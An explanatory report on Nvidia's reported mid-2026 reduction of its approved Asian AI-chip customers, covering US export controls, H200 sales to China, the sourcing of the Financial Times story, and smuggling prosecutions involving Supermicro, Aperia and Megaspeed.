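# Nvidia's July 2026 cut to its list of approved AI chip customers in Asia

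## Why can Nvidia's best AI chips be sold in Singapore but not in China?

The California company Nvidia designs most of the world's processors for training and running artificial intelligence models. US law restricts the sale of its best ones to China. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had removed more than half of its Asian customers from its white list, an unpublished internal list of the Asian firms it had cleared to buy its AI chips. The reported aim was to stop the chips from reaching China through other countries.

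Such a list matters because US law treats buyers in Singapore and China very differently. In early 2026 a Singaporean company with no Chinese owner could buy Nvidia's fastest chips without asking the US government for permission, while a company in Shenzhen needed a licence that the government would almost certainly refuse. The difference comes from the wording of the US rules, and it is hard to enforce because of how the chips get from Nvidia to their users.

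### The path of one server

An AI chip is a processor built to train and run AI models. Nvidia's H100 and H200 data centre chips belong to its Hopper generation, and the faster B200 and B300 belong to the next generation, Blackwell. Most buyers get the chips already installed in AI servers, which are computers that hold several AI chips (commonly eight) along with ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble the servers.

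One such server might reach Singapore through a chain of companies. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips, and Nvidia sells them to a server maker. The server maker builds the machine and sells it to a reseller, which sells it to a neocloud, a usually young company whose main business is renting out computing power from AI chips. The neocloud installs the server in a data centre and rents its capacity to tenants, who may be in Singapore or abroad. They use the server over a network without possessing it, which export lawyers call remote access.

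Nvidia knows for certain who bought the chips at the first of these sales, but it knows less about later buyers. Its report for the quarter to 26 April 2026 separates "direct customers", who buy from Nvidia, from "indirect customers", who buy through direct customers. Direct customers include server makers, distributors, system integrators and some cloud companies and AI developers, and three of them accounted for 54% of the quarter's revenue. For indirect customers, Nvidia gives only an estimate based on purchase orders, product specifications, its own sales data and other sources. It assigns revenue to a region by where the direct customer is headquartered, and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere.

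Nvidia's chips often end up outside the country where its accounts record the sale. For the financial year to January 2026, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan came from end customers in the United States and Europe. A sale recorded under Taiwan may therefore be for servers in Texas, and nobody outside the company can tell from the accounts how many such servers are in Singapore or Malaysia.

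These figures are for investors, and on a large order Nvidia's sales staff may well know the neocloud by name. Tenants are harder to identify because Nvidia sells them nothing. The same quarterly report does mention one very large tenant, an AI company that accounted for a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers, but an ordinary tenant doesn't appear in the chain of sales. To identify the end user, the organisation that finally uses the chips, Nvidia depends on due diligence (the checks a seller makes on who a buyer is and what it will do with the goods) and on what server makers, resellers and neoclouds choose to tell it.

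### The US controls, from October 2022

The controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued rules on advanced chips and computers that contain them. The rules required sellers to get an export licence, which is US government permission to ship a controlled product to a given buyer or country, before sending these goods to China. BIS wanted to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance programmes, and it argued that AI models trained on these chips could improve the design of advanced weapons.

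A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) issued expanded chip rules, most of which took effect on 17 November 2023. These rules explain most of the contrast between Singapore and China. BIS extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to several groups of countries that it already treated with caution for reasons such as national security or a US arms embargo. Singapore was in none of those groups. BIS also began to consider where a buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, had its headquarters. If the parent was based in China, BIS applied a "presumption of denial" to applications to supply the buyer, wherever the buyer was. Under this presumption, officials refuse unless they find a strong reason to approve. A Singaporean-owned neocloud could therefore order Blackwell servers without a licence, while the Singapore subsidiary of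 a Chinese internet company needed one and was unlikely to get it.

The US government kept tightening the rules for China itself. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that even the H20, a weaker chip the company had been selling there, needed a licence. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20 products that quarter before the order came (Nvidia, 2025). It then took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use, and could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20 products.

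Eight months later, on 8 December 2025, President Donald Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia ship the H200 to approved customers in China. The chip was a generation old by then but much more powerful than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the January rule as the follow-up to that announcement in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). In it, the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

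The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits, a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP, the measure of computing power in US chip rules, is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The H200 performs roughly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000. It is below both limits. Blackwell chips such as the B200 and B300 are not, so the presumption of denial still applies to them.

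Case-by-case review came with a good many conditions. An applicant had to certify, among other things, that:

- the sale would not delay any order from a customer in the United States or use up factory capacity needed for one;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau would stay at or below half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States;
- the Chinese recipient would screen its own customers, so that no unauthorised party could use the chips by remote access;
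- an independent laboratory in the United States would test a sample of each shipment before export.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the laboratory test meant that a chip bound for Shenzhen had to enter the United States first. Nvidia told investors that each chip would be subject to a 25% tariff on entry.

The rule covered only exports from the United States to end users in China and Macau. A reseller in Singapore that wanted to send its H200s on to China still faced a presumption of denial.

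### How many H200s China bought

Beijing was slow to take up the offer. Within days of Trump's announcement, McNamee's *Beijing to limit access to Nvidia's H200 chips despite export approval* relayed a Financial Times report that Chinese regulators were discussing how to ration the H200. Buyers would probably have to apply for approval and explain why Chinese suppliers could not meet their needs. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for the sales by arguing that they would make China dependent on US technology. Chinese officials also seem to have thought the sales would create this dependence, which they did not want.

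For months, almost no H200s reached China. On 24 February 2026 David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House of Representatives committee that Nvidia had sold none there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Washington had begun to grant licences for small amounts that month, but by late April Nvidia had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether China would let any of the chips in. In mid-July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

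Deliveries to China picked up over the summer. The first licensed H200s shipped in the quarter to 26 July and made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). By the middle of August, the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the chips, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Their US licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

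On 17 November 2026, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, the latest figure, and was no longer shipping any. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The China sales were about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter.

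Kress gave the value of the sales but not the number of chips. Together with the previous quarter's sales, the value comes to less than $3.3 billion. At an assumed $25,000 to $40,000 a chip, that would buy an estimated maximum of roughly 80,000 to 130,000 H200s. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports a much larger number. It says two unnamed people told Reuters in early November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. If Nvidia's reported sales covered all of those chips, it would have sold them for about $5,500 each, which is not believable. Either Nvidia's figure for licensed China sales left out most of the Hong Kong stock, or the count is too high. Nvidia did not respond to Reuters's questions.

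Even fewer chips entered the mainland with Beijing's consent. Reuters's sources said several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, which suggests a total in the tens of thousands. The technology publication The Information had reported in July that Beijing's approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, for training AI models, and that officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for running the models. Beijing's policy therefore fell slightly short of refusal, though the result was much the same for most would-be buyers.

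### Three ways to use a chip that China cannot buy

With the H200 rationed and Blackwell chips off limits, a Chinese company that wanted Nvidia's best hardware in early 2026 had to look abroad. It could do so in three ways, which the law treated differently.

| Route | What happens | The law in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | A buyer outside China declares itself the end user, and the servers then travel on to China | Illegal without a licence, which BIS presumed it would deny |
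| Purchase by a foreign subsidiary | A company abroad with a Chinese ultimate parent buys servers and runs them there | Allowed only with a licence, which BIS presumed it would deny |
| Rental abroad | A Chinese company pays a neocloud outside China for remote access | Generally lawful, with no licence needed for the rental itself |

Smuggling is a form of diversion, the movement of a controlled product to a buyer or country other than the one declared. Smugglers exploit the length of the supply chain. The paperwork for the first sale can be accurate, and the false statement can come two sales later, when a reseller or a neocloud names an end user that does not intend to keep the machines.

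A subsidiary can buy chips without lying about where the servers will be located. The seller has to find out who owns the buyer, which can be hard to trace through a chain of holding companies. After the January 2026 rule, a Chinese company that wanted H200s for a data centre in Shenzhen could have its application judged on the merits, but its own subsidiary in Singapore still faced the presumption of denial for the same chip. BIS addressed Chinese-owned buyers again in guidance issued in May 2026.

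Rental was the widest opening in the controls. The statute behind them, as the Bureau of Industry and Security describes it, authorises the regulation of exports, re-exports and transfers of items, but a tenant who logs in from Beijing to a server in Singapore receives no item. The January rule covers remote access only as a condition of the H200 licences. Applicants had to list any remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran, as well as users elsewhere whose ultimate parent was headquartered in one of those eight places. A Singaporean neocloud that had bought its Blackwell servers without a licence did not have to file such a list.

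## What exactly was reported in July 2026, and how well is it established?

On 13 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had vetted its Asian customers for a new white list, and that more than half of them had failed and could no longer buy its AI chips. The newspaper cited three unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters summarised the article the same day but could not immediately verify it. In early December those three people still appeared to be the only sources for the list's existence and the size of the cut. There is better evidence that Washington had put pressure on Nvidia and that the company checks customers' sites.

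### The claims and the evidence for them

The Financial Times sells its articles by subscription, and several later accounts lean on the Reuters summary, which has seven main claims.

| Claim of 13 July | Evidence besides the three unnamed people |
|---|---|
| Nvidia introduced a white list of companies that had passed tougher compliance checks | None known |
| More than half of its previous customers failed the first review and lost their authorisation | None known |
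| Neoclouds in particular failed | Indirect: Nvidia singled out neoclouds for an extra requirement in November |
| Nvidia had stepped up due diligence in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan "over the past few months" | Partial: Nvidia later confirmed checks at customer sites, but gave no countries or starting date |
| Rejected customers can reapply after making changes | None known |
| Nvidia acted after pressure from Washington | Strong for the pressure, none known for its effect on Nvidia |
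| The US Commerce Department provides oversight and political backing | None known |

Three sources are a reasonable basis for a news story, but the reliability of "more than half" depends on who they were. Someone at a neocloud that had failed the review would know its result and perhaps those of a few rivals. Only someone at Nvidia, or an official who had seen its records, would know the overall proportion. The three may also have known different things. Reuters mentions them alongside the stepped-up checks, whereas *Nvidia cuts list of approved Asian chip buyers by more than half* (Wang, 2026) cites them as sources for the removals. All three may have vouched for everything, or one may have supplied the proportion while the other two confirmed only that the checks had become stricter.

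It is unclear what Nvidia removed the customers from. In the Reuters summary, the white list consists of companies that passed the checks, yet the companies that failed were removed from the same list. Most likely, Nvidia already had a larger group of authorised buyers, reviewed them, and put only those that passed on the new list. In that case, the rejected firms lost an authorisation but were never on the white list. The effect on a rejected neocloud would be much the same, but the policy would be less new, because it would mean an earlier system of authorisation existed. The summary does not explain how that system worked.

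The claim about neoclouds is also ambiguous. Neoclouds may have failed at a higher rate than other customers, or they may have made up most of the failures because they made up most of the customers. On 30 November Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. So Nvidia regarded these firms as a particular risk by then, which fits the July claim. But a good deal had happened since July, and the requirement is not evidence of who failed a review months earlier.

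The pressure from Washington is easier to document. In a letter dated 1 June 2026 on the Senate Banking Committee's website, a senator asked Nvidia about its compliance with export controls and the accuracy of its public statements on diversion. The senator cited several Justice Department cases, including one involving $510 million in servers. BIS had issued its guidance on Chinese-owned buyers abroad a day earlier, according to The Next Web's 14 July article *Nvidia builds a white list*.

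Neither of these can have started the tightening if it really began several months before 13 July. US prosecutors' March charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro came early enough to have done so, and officials may have pressed Nvidia in private before that. But the Financial Times's sources are the only evidence linking the pressure to Nvidia's decision.

The claim about the Commerce Department's role is the vaguest of the seven. "Oversight and political backing" could mean that officials reviewed the list name by name, or only that they told Nvidia they approved of it. If officials chose the names, the list would work rather like a licensing system without published rules, rather than a company policy that the government encouraged. The department did not immediately respond to Reuters.

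### What Nvidia has said

Nvidia did not immediately respond to Reuters either, which had asked outside regular business hours. Tom's Hardware could not immediately reach the company for *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*, and The Next Web wrote on 14 July that Nvidia had not commented publicly. A day or so of silence about a newspaper report is ordinary, and is little evidence of whether the report is true.

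Tom's Hardware quoted Huang as saying "We insist our partners are compliant" directly after a sentence about the cut in customers, but he made the remark in May, after Taiwan began its operations against chip smuggling. It is therefore not a comment on the white list, though it shows that Nvidia was asking its partners to improve their compliance before July.

On 17 November, when it was under heavy scrutiny from Congress, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls. The announcement covers the committee's members, meetings and outside advisers, but does not mention a white list or rejected customers.

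The announcement of 30 November is closer to the July report. In it, Nvidia promised to "continue conducting post-shipment verifications at customer sites" to make sure products stay where the rules allow. The word "continue" implies that such checks were already under way, which supports the Financial Times's claim that staff visited customers' data centres. But Nvidia did not say when the checks had begun, or whether a customer that failed one could lose its right to buy.

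Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, relayed Bloomberg's assessment that the November measures were a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. This is consistent with the July report that Nvidia had already turned away more than half of its customers in a region, even though that could look like an earlier shift. A company can argue against stricter laws while vetting its own customers more strictly, and it may even vet them in the hope of avoiding such laws.

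Huang, who was chief executive again by 30 November after Kress's interim term, then faced two rounds of questions in Congress. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that a global team at Nvidia evaluated potential sales, carried out due diligence and looked for warning signs. His description of the team's work does not include a list of approved customers. He also wrote that no company could stop smuggling on its own.

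In the same statement, Huang said he believed Nvidia had never knowingly supplied restricted chips to a buyer that was passing them on to China or was going to. *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he had given two House committees much the same assurance on 1 December. The assurance is compatible with the July report because it concerns only what Nvidia believed at the time of a sale. Nvidia could have sold chips to a neocloud in good faith, found in the spring that it could not account for the neocloud's tenants, and rejected the neocloud without concluding that it had diverted any chips.

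The published accounts of the two sessions focus on topics other than the customer list. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Hendrix (2026) summarizes the senators' questions as covering smuggling, Nvidia's sales to the Singapore company Megaspeed, and Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The transcript of the House interview is more than 250 pages long. According to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026), the committees counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in it. Even a direct question about the list might therefore not have got a clear answer.

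Nvidia says it cut off at least one Asian customer, Megaspeed, but that it did so in 2025, before the reported white list. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg finding that the company kept importing Nvidia's chips afterwards. Either Nvidia's ban was incomplete or Megaspeed found another seller. The same could be true of the firms that Nvidia reportedly rejected in 2026, so even confirmed removal from the list would not prove that a customer stopped receiving chips.

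None of these statements confirms or denies the July report. Nvidia could also have addressed the list on an earnings call or in a regulatory filing without attracting much notice, so the list's absence from a few announcements is weak evidence either way.

### How the story changed in the retelling

Many people saw versions of the story that were broader or more definite than the Reuters summary. Some of the confusion probably began with the Financial Times. Newsquawk's *NVIDIA (NVDA) more than halved the number of Asian customers*, a news flash for financial traders, starts with almost the same words as Reuters, which suggests that both took "Asian customers" from the newspaper. But Reuters names only Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, as the places where Nvidia stepped up its checks.

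Later reports differ on which customers "more than half" refers to. The Next Web applied it to customers in those three countries. Webull's *Nvidia Reportedly Cuts More Than Half of Its Asian AI Chip Customers*, from the brokerage's news service, refers to all of Asia in its headline but "parts of Asia" in its first sentence. TaiwanPlus' *Nvidia Slashes Asia Buyer List* refers only to Asia. The difference greatly affects the implied size of the cut, because a review of all of Asia would also include Taiwan, South Korea and India.

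TaiwanPlus, a Taiwanese broadcaster, also reported that Nvidia had "slashed" its white list. This implies that a longer list already existed, whereas Reuters described the list as new. *Nvidia Halves Its List of Authorized Buyers in Asia* (2026), a blog post by the web-hosting company Hostzealot, calls the customers "partners" and the review a "purge". Nvidia's partners include firms that assemble and sell its products, so a reader could easily conclude that Nvidia had dropped its distributors rather than the neoclouds that buy from them.

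The Next Web's article also enlarged the government's role, beginning with "pressure from Washington" but ending with a register that Nvidia keeps "at the request of a government". Pressure can consist of hearings, letters and prosecutions that leave a company to decide how to react, whereas a request for a list would make the US government effectively responsible for it. There is no such request in the Reuters summary.

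Other retellings made the evidence look stronger than it was. Reuters wrote that it could not verify the Financial Times report, but *Nvidia Just Cut Half Its Asia AI Chip Buyers*, a blog post by the electronic parts distributor Fusion Worldwide, says that Reuters had confirmed it. Webull credited the news to Reuters "via the Financial Times", which also suggests that each outlet had its own information. All these accounts rely on the one Financial Times article and its three sources.

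Fusion Worldwide also said in its blog post that Nvidia used to check only where a shipment was going, and closed a loophole in July by starting to check who owned the buyer. The Reuters summary mentions visits to data centres, checks on contracts and interviews with end users, but no ownership test. Nvidia may well have applied one, given the BIS guidance in May. But US rules had required a licence since 2023 for sales of these chips to companies with a Chinese ultimate parent, so the loophole Fusion Worldwide described was not in the law.

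Tom's Hardware describes the checks in two ways. Its headline says Nvidia called customers to find out whether their businesses were genuine, while its text says Nvidia interviewed end users, as the Reuters summary does. These are different checks, because the end user is often a neocloud's tenant. Calling the neocloud can confirm little more than that someone answers the phone, while trying to interview the tenant might reveal that it does not exist or is not the company named in the contract.

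### What is still unknown

Four gaps limit what anyone can conclude from the report:

- **The number of firms.** The Financial Times did not say how many companies remained on the list, according to The Next Web, and Reuters gives no number for the time before the review. "More than half" would be true of 6 customers out of 10 and of 150 out of 200.
- **Their names.** Without them, outsiders cannot look up who owned the rejected firms, or check whether these firms went on importing Nvidia's servers.
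- **The criteria.** Nvidia has not published the conditions for passing or for reapplying. A firm might have failed because its tenants looked suspicious, or because its paperwork was incomplete.
- **Their share of sales.** The report counts customers and leaves out how much they bought.

Removing more than half of its customers in the region could reduce Nvidia's sales there by much less than half. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that Nvidia had 40 customers in the region, which together ordered 1,000 servers a quarter, and that it removed 25 of them, or 62.5%. If those 25 had ordered 150 of the servers, or 6 each, and the remaining 15 had ordered 850, or about 57 each, Nvidia would lose 15% of its sales in the region.

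If all 40 customers had instead ordered 25 servers each, the same removals would reduce Nvidia's sales by 625 servers, or 62.5%. A newspaper could report both cases as a cut of more than half. The loss might also be temporary, and Nvidia's total sales need not fall at all if the 15 remaining customers, or buyers in other regions, bought the servers that the rejected firms no longer could.

There is little public evidence to show which case is closer to the truth. If many of the rejected firms are small neoclouds, the loss may be modest, but a few neoclouds place very large orders. Nvidia's sales are concentrated among a few direct customers, but these may be server makers that sell on to neoclouds, so the concentration doesn't show how much Nvidia would lose. Nvidia's shares fell by about 3.5% on the day of the report, but The Next Web attributed this to a wider fall in chip stocks.

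The share of sales would still not show how many diverted chips had passed through the rejected firms. In the invented example, the 25 small customers might have been responsible for all of the region's smuggling or none of it, and one large customer among the remaining 15 could have diverted more servers than those 25 ever bought.

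## Which cases exposed Nvidia's sales channels in Asia?

Most of the public evidence about how Nvidia's chips were diverted through Asia comes from criminal cases in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan, and from a US investigation of the Singapore neocloud Megaspeed. These cases provide names, dates and sums for the kind of sale the white list was supposed to prevent, but they don't show which firms Nvidia reportedly rejected in July 2026. Most of this evidence is still allegation. By early December 2026, only one defendant in these cases, a broker charged alongside a co-founder of Supermicro, was reported to have pleaded guilty.

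### The Supermicro case

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men accused of conspiring to divert AI servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro in 1993 and was a senior vice president and board member. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors called a broker and "fixer". Each faced three conspiracy charges, and the most serious carries up to 20 years in prison.

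The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers from Supermicro as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan. The servers then went to Company-1, which sent them on to China through a logistics firm. Supermicro's staff had to approve such orders, so the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly gave them false documents naming Company-1 as the end user.

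The $2.5 billion figure usually given for the case is the value of the servers that Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that the three men were accused of helping to smuggle at least that much. Prosecutors do accuse them of conspiring to divert billions of dollars' worth of servers, but they give a figure for actual diversion in only one period. They allege that at least $510 million worth of servers, about a fifth of the $2.5 billion, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Much of the rest may also have gone there, but the department's announcement gives no total.

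Prosecutors also allege that the defendants tried to deceive inspectors. In August 2025, Supermicro's compliance staff audited a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. The defendants had allegedly staged it to look as though the servers, which had already gone to China, were still there. They allegedly tried the same deception during a US Commerce Department inspection later that year. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, the indictment accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce officer during that inspection. Prosecutors describe an attempt to pass the inspection, so it is unclear whether the officer was deceived.

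Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including one concerning obstruction of justice that was added after March. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has a deal with prosecutors and is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has left Supermicro's board and pleaded not guilty. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that his trial may begin in March 2027. Chang, whom prosecutors described as a fugitive in March, had still not appeared in court in October.

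Sun's plea is strong evidence that a smuggling scheme existed, but it does not prove what Liaw or Chang did. Liaw can dispute Sun's account at trial.

Supermicro is not a defendant, and told Reuters in March that it had cooperated with investigators. It ended Sun's contract and cut ties with the other two men. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Supermicro's independent directors had opened their own investigation, for which the board hired the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the firm brought in forensic accountants. In August the company said that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. That statement does not cover Liaw, who was a senior leader until prosecutors charged him.

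Constantin also reported that prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China about a week before Sun's plea. In mid-November, the US government counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office.

### The Singapore prosecutions

Singapore's main case is older than the American one and also involves Supermicro, but as an alleged victim. On 27 February 2025, prosecutors there charged three men with fraud over server purchases. A few days later, the law minister, K Shanmugam, told reporters that the servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, according to Fortune (2025). Singapore was investigating whether the servers contained Nvidia chips that US rules barred from China. Prosecutors valued the transactions at $390 million, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore fraud case involves $390 million in transactions*.

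Prosecutors charged a fourth person in the case in April 2026. In July, they added charges against all four people and charged companies for the first time in the investigation (Singapore Police Force, *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges*, 2026).

Three of the accused, Alan Wei, Aaron Woon and Jenny Lim, were key officers of Aperia, a group of three companies. Between November 2023 and February 2025 they allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that one of the Aperia companies would be the end user of the servers they were buying. Police say this was false. The fourth, Li Ming, allegedly controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. He is accused of telling Supermicro twice in November 2023 that Luxuriate would keep the servers and lease them to others. He also faces charges of fraudulent trading and of helping someone get into another company's bank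 account.

Police allege that Wei put about S$38 million from crime towards buying a house they valued at S$55 million, or US$42.4 million at the exchange rate in the Taipei Times (2026). They have seized about S$1 million in bank accounts, but for the house they have only issued an order that stops its disposal. Wei now faces 11 charges, nine of them brought on 6 July, according to Singapore Law Watch. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

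The Aperia companies deny the allegations and say that they and Wei are cooperating fully with the authorities. When The Edge Singapore reported on the case in July, Woon and Lim had not said how they would plead.

Singapore chose fraud charges because it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. It acts when somebody breaks Singaporean law, for instance by lying to a supplier. As the police describe them, the main charges concern what the accused told Dell, Supermicro and Asus, so a court could convict without deciding where the servers ended up. The authorities have said the servers may have contained Nvidia chips, but Digital Watch noted that the authorities did not specify whether these were restricted models. The prosecutions are therefore good evidence of alleged false end users, but much weaker evidence of how many restricted chips reached China.

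### Taiwan, and an Nvidia manager

When Taiwan began operations against chip smuggling in May 2026, Huang spoke about compliant partners, attributing the problem to the companies that build and sell servers.

Three months later, Taiwanese authorities indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents to hide illegal exports of AI servers to China. They included an Nvidia senior manager and two Taiwan-based Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which quotes the technology site Ars Technica.

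The indictment does not prove its allegations, and even if the manager was involved, Nvidia's leadership may not have known about the exports, because the manager might have hidden them from colleagues. Still, this accusation comes closest to the company, since neither the American announcement of the Supermicro charges nor the Singaporean police statement accuses anyone at Nvidia. The indictment came six weeks after the Financial Times report on the white list, so it cannot explain Nvidia's decision, although the May operations might have contributed to it.

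### Megaspeed

Megaspeed has caused Nvidia more political trouble than any other Asian customer, partly because Nvidia knew the company well. But no court has heard a case against Megaspeed, and no US agency has publicly found that it diverted chips.

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters report based largely on business filings. On its website, the company calls itself an Nvidia Cloud Partner in the Asia-Pacific region and offers access to Nvidia's H100 systems and to the GB200 NVL72, a rack of Blackwell chips.

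Megaspeed's cash flow statement shows only $844,555 spent on investing activities in 2024, although its assets grew by almost $3 billion that year. The company may have obtained equipment without paying up front, by leasing it or buying it on credit. But someone must then have accepted a very large risk on a business that had earned no revenue in 2023.

It is also unclear who ran Megaspeed. Its filings list two officers, both Singapore citizens, who hold the same positions at its sole owner, the Singapore company Swiftdata. Reuters cited media reports that Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, was Megaspeed's managing director for eight months, until late 2023. But US officials say they interviewed her as its chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left that August. She may have kept running the company without appearing in its filings. If so, a supplier that checked only the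 register would have missed her.

In a letter published in October 2025, Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed's ownership and its ties to US chip companies (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). This was the first prominent demand from Congress. Drawing on a New York Times investigation, he wrote that Megaspeed was a spin-off of a company owned by the Chinese government and had accounted for nearly 2% of one US company's worldwide data-centre sales in a year. Some of its chips had passed through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under US sanctions.

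Cotton also wrote that US officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. This evidence is ambiguous because the chips had not gone to China, at least not yet, but a neocloud earns nothing from chips it has not switched on, so they may have been meant for use elsewhere.

The Commerce Department had in fact been investigating Megaspeed for about a year by then. The public learned this on 17 November 2026, when the department and the Department of Justice (2026) issued a joint statement with a timeline:

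- In 2024 Commerce opened an investigation after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity.
- In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month US agents and Singaporean officials also inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

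The order of events suggests that Nvidia stopped selling because of the request for records, but the two departments do not say so. According to Cotton's letter, however, Megaspeed itself stopped buying from Nvidia once Malaysia and Singapore began to act against smuggling that summer. Both explanations could be true, but neither accounts for the imports that Bloomberg found after the ban.

Nvidia's ban applied only to Nvidia. The US government imposed a general one 17 months later, in November 2026, when BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, a public list of foreign organisations that nobody may supply with US-controlled goods without a licence. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) explains that the rule covers companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Swiftdata, and sets a presumption of denial for licence applications.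 BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven were or would become involved in diversion, but did not state that any diversion had taken place.

One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, according to a Reuters report that CNBC relayed. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use all legal avenues to protect its rights.

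Megaspeed also rejects the suspicion. It says that the media reports about it lack verifiable evidence, that it cooperated with US inspections, and that it takes export controls seriously. It has hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Auditors could compare a full count with Nvidia's sales records, but nobody has published one so far.

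As of 11 November, no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Commerce had paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request. Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged Commerce over its handling of restrictions on the company, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Singapore's police have also been investigating Megaspeed since October 2025 for suspected breaches of domestic law.

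In November 2026, Reuters reported that the United States was looking into a relationship between Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and Alice Huang. According to CNBC's account in Bot Mutiny, he left his post amid the reports and was returning to it when BIS listed Megaspeed later that month.

### The buyer in the middle, and what Nvidia could have known

The American and Singaporean charges repeatedly involve intermediaries in Southeast Asia that buy servers in their own names and say they will keep them. Company-1, the Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life allegedly did this. Megaspeed held the same position in the supply chain, but nobody has shown that it passed any servers on.

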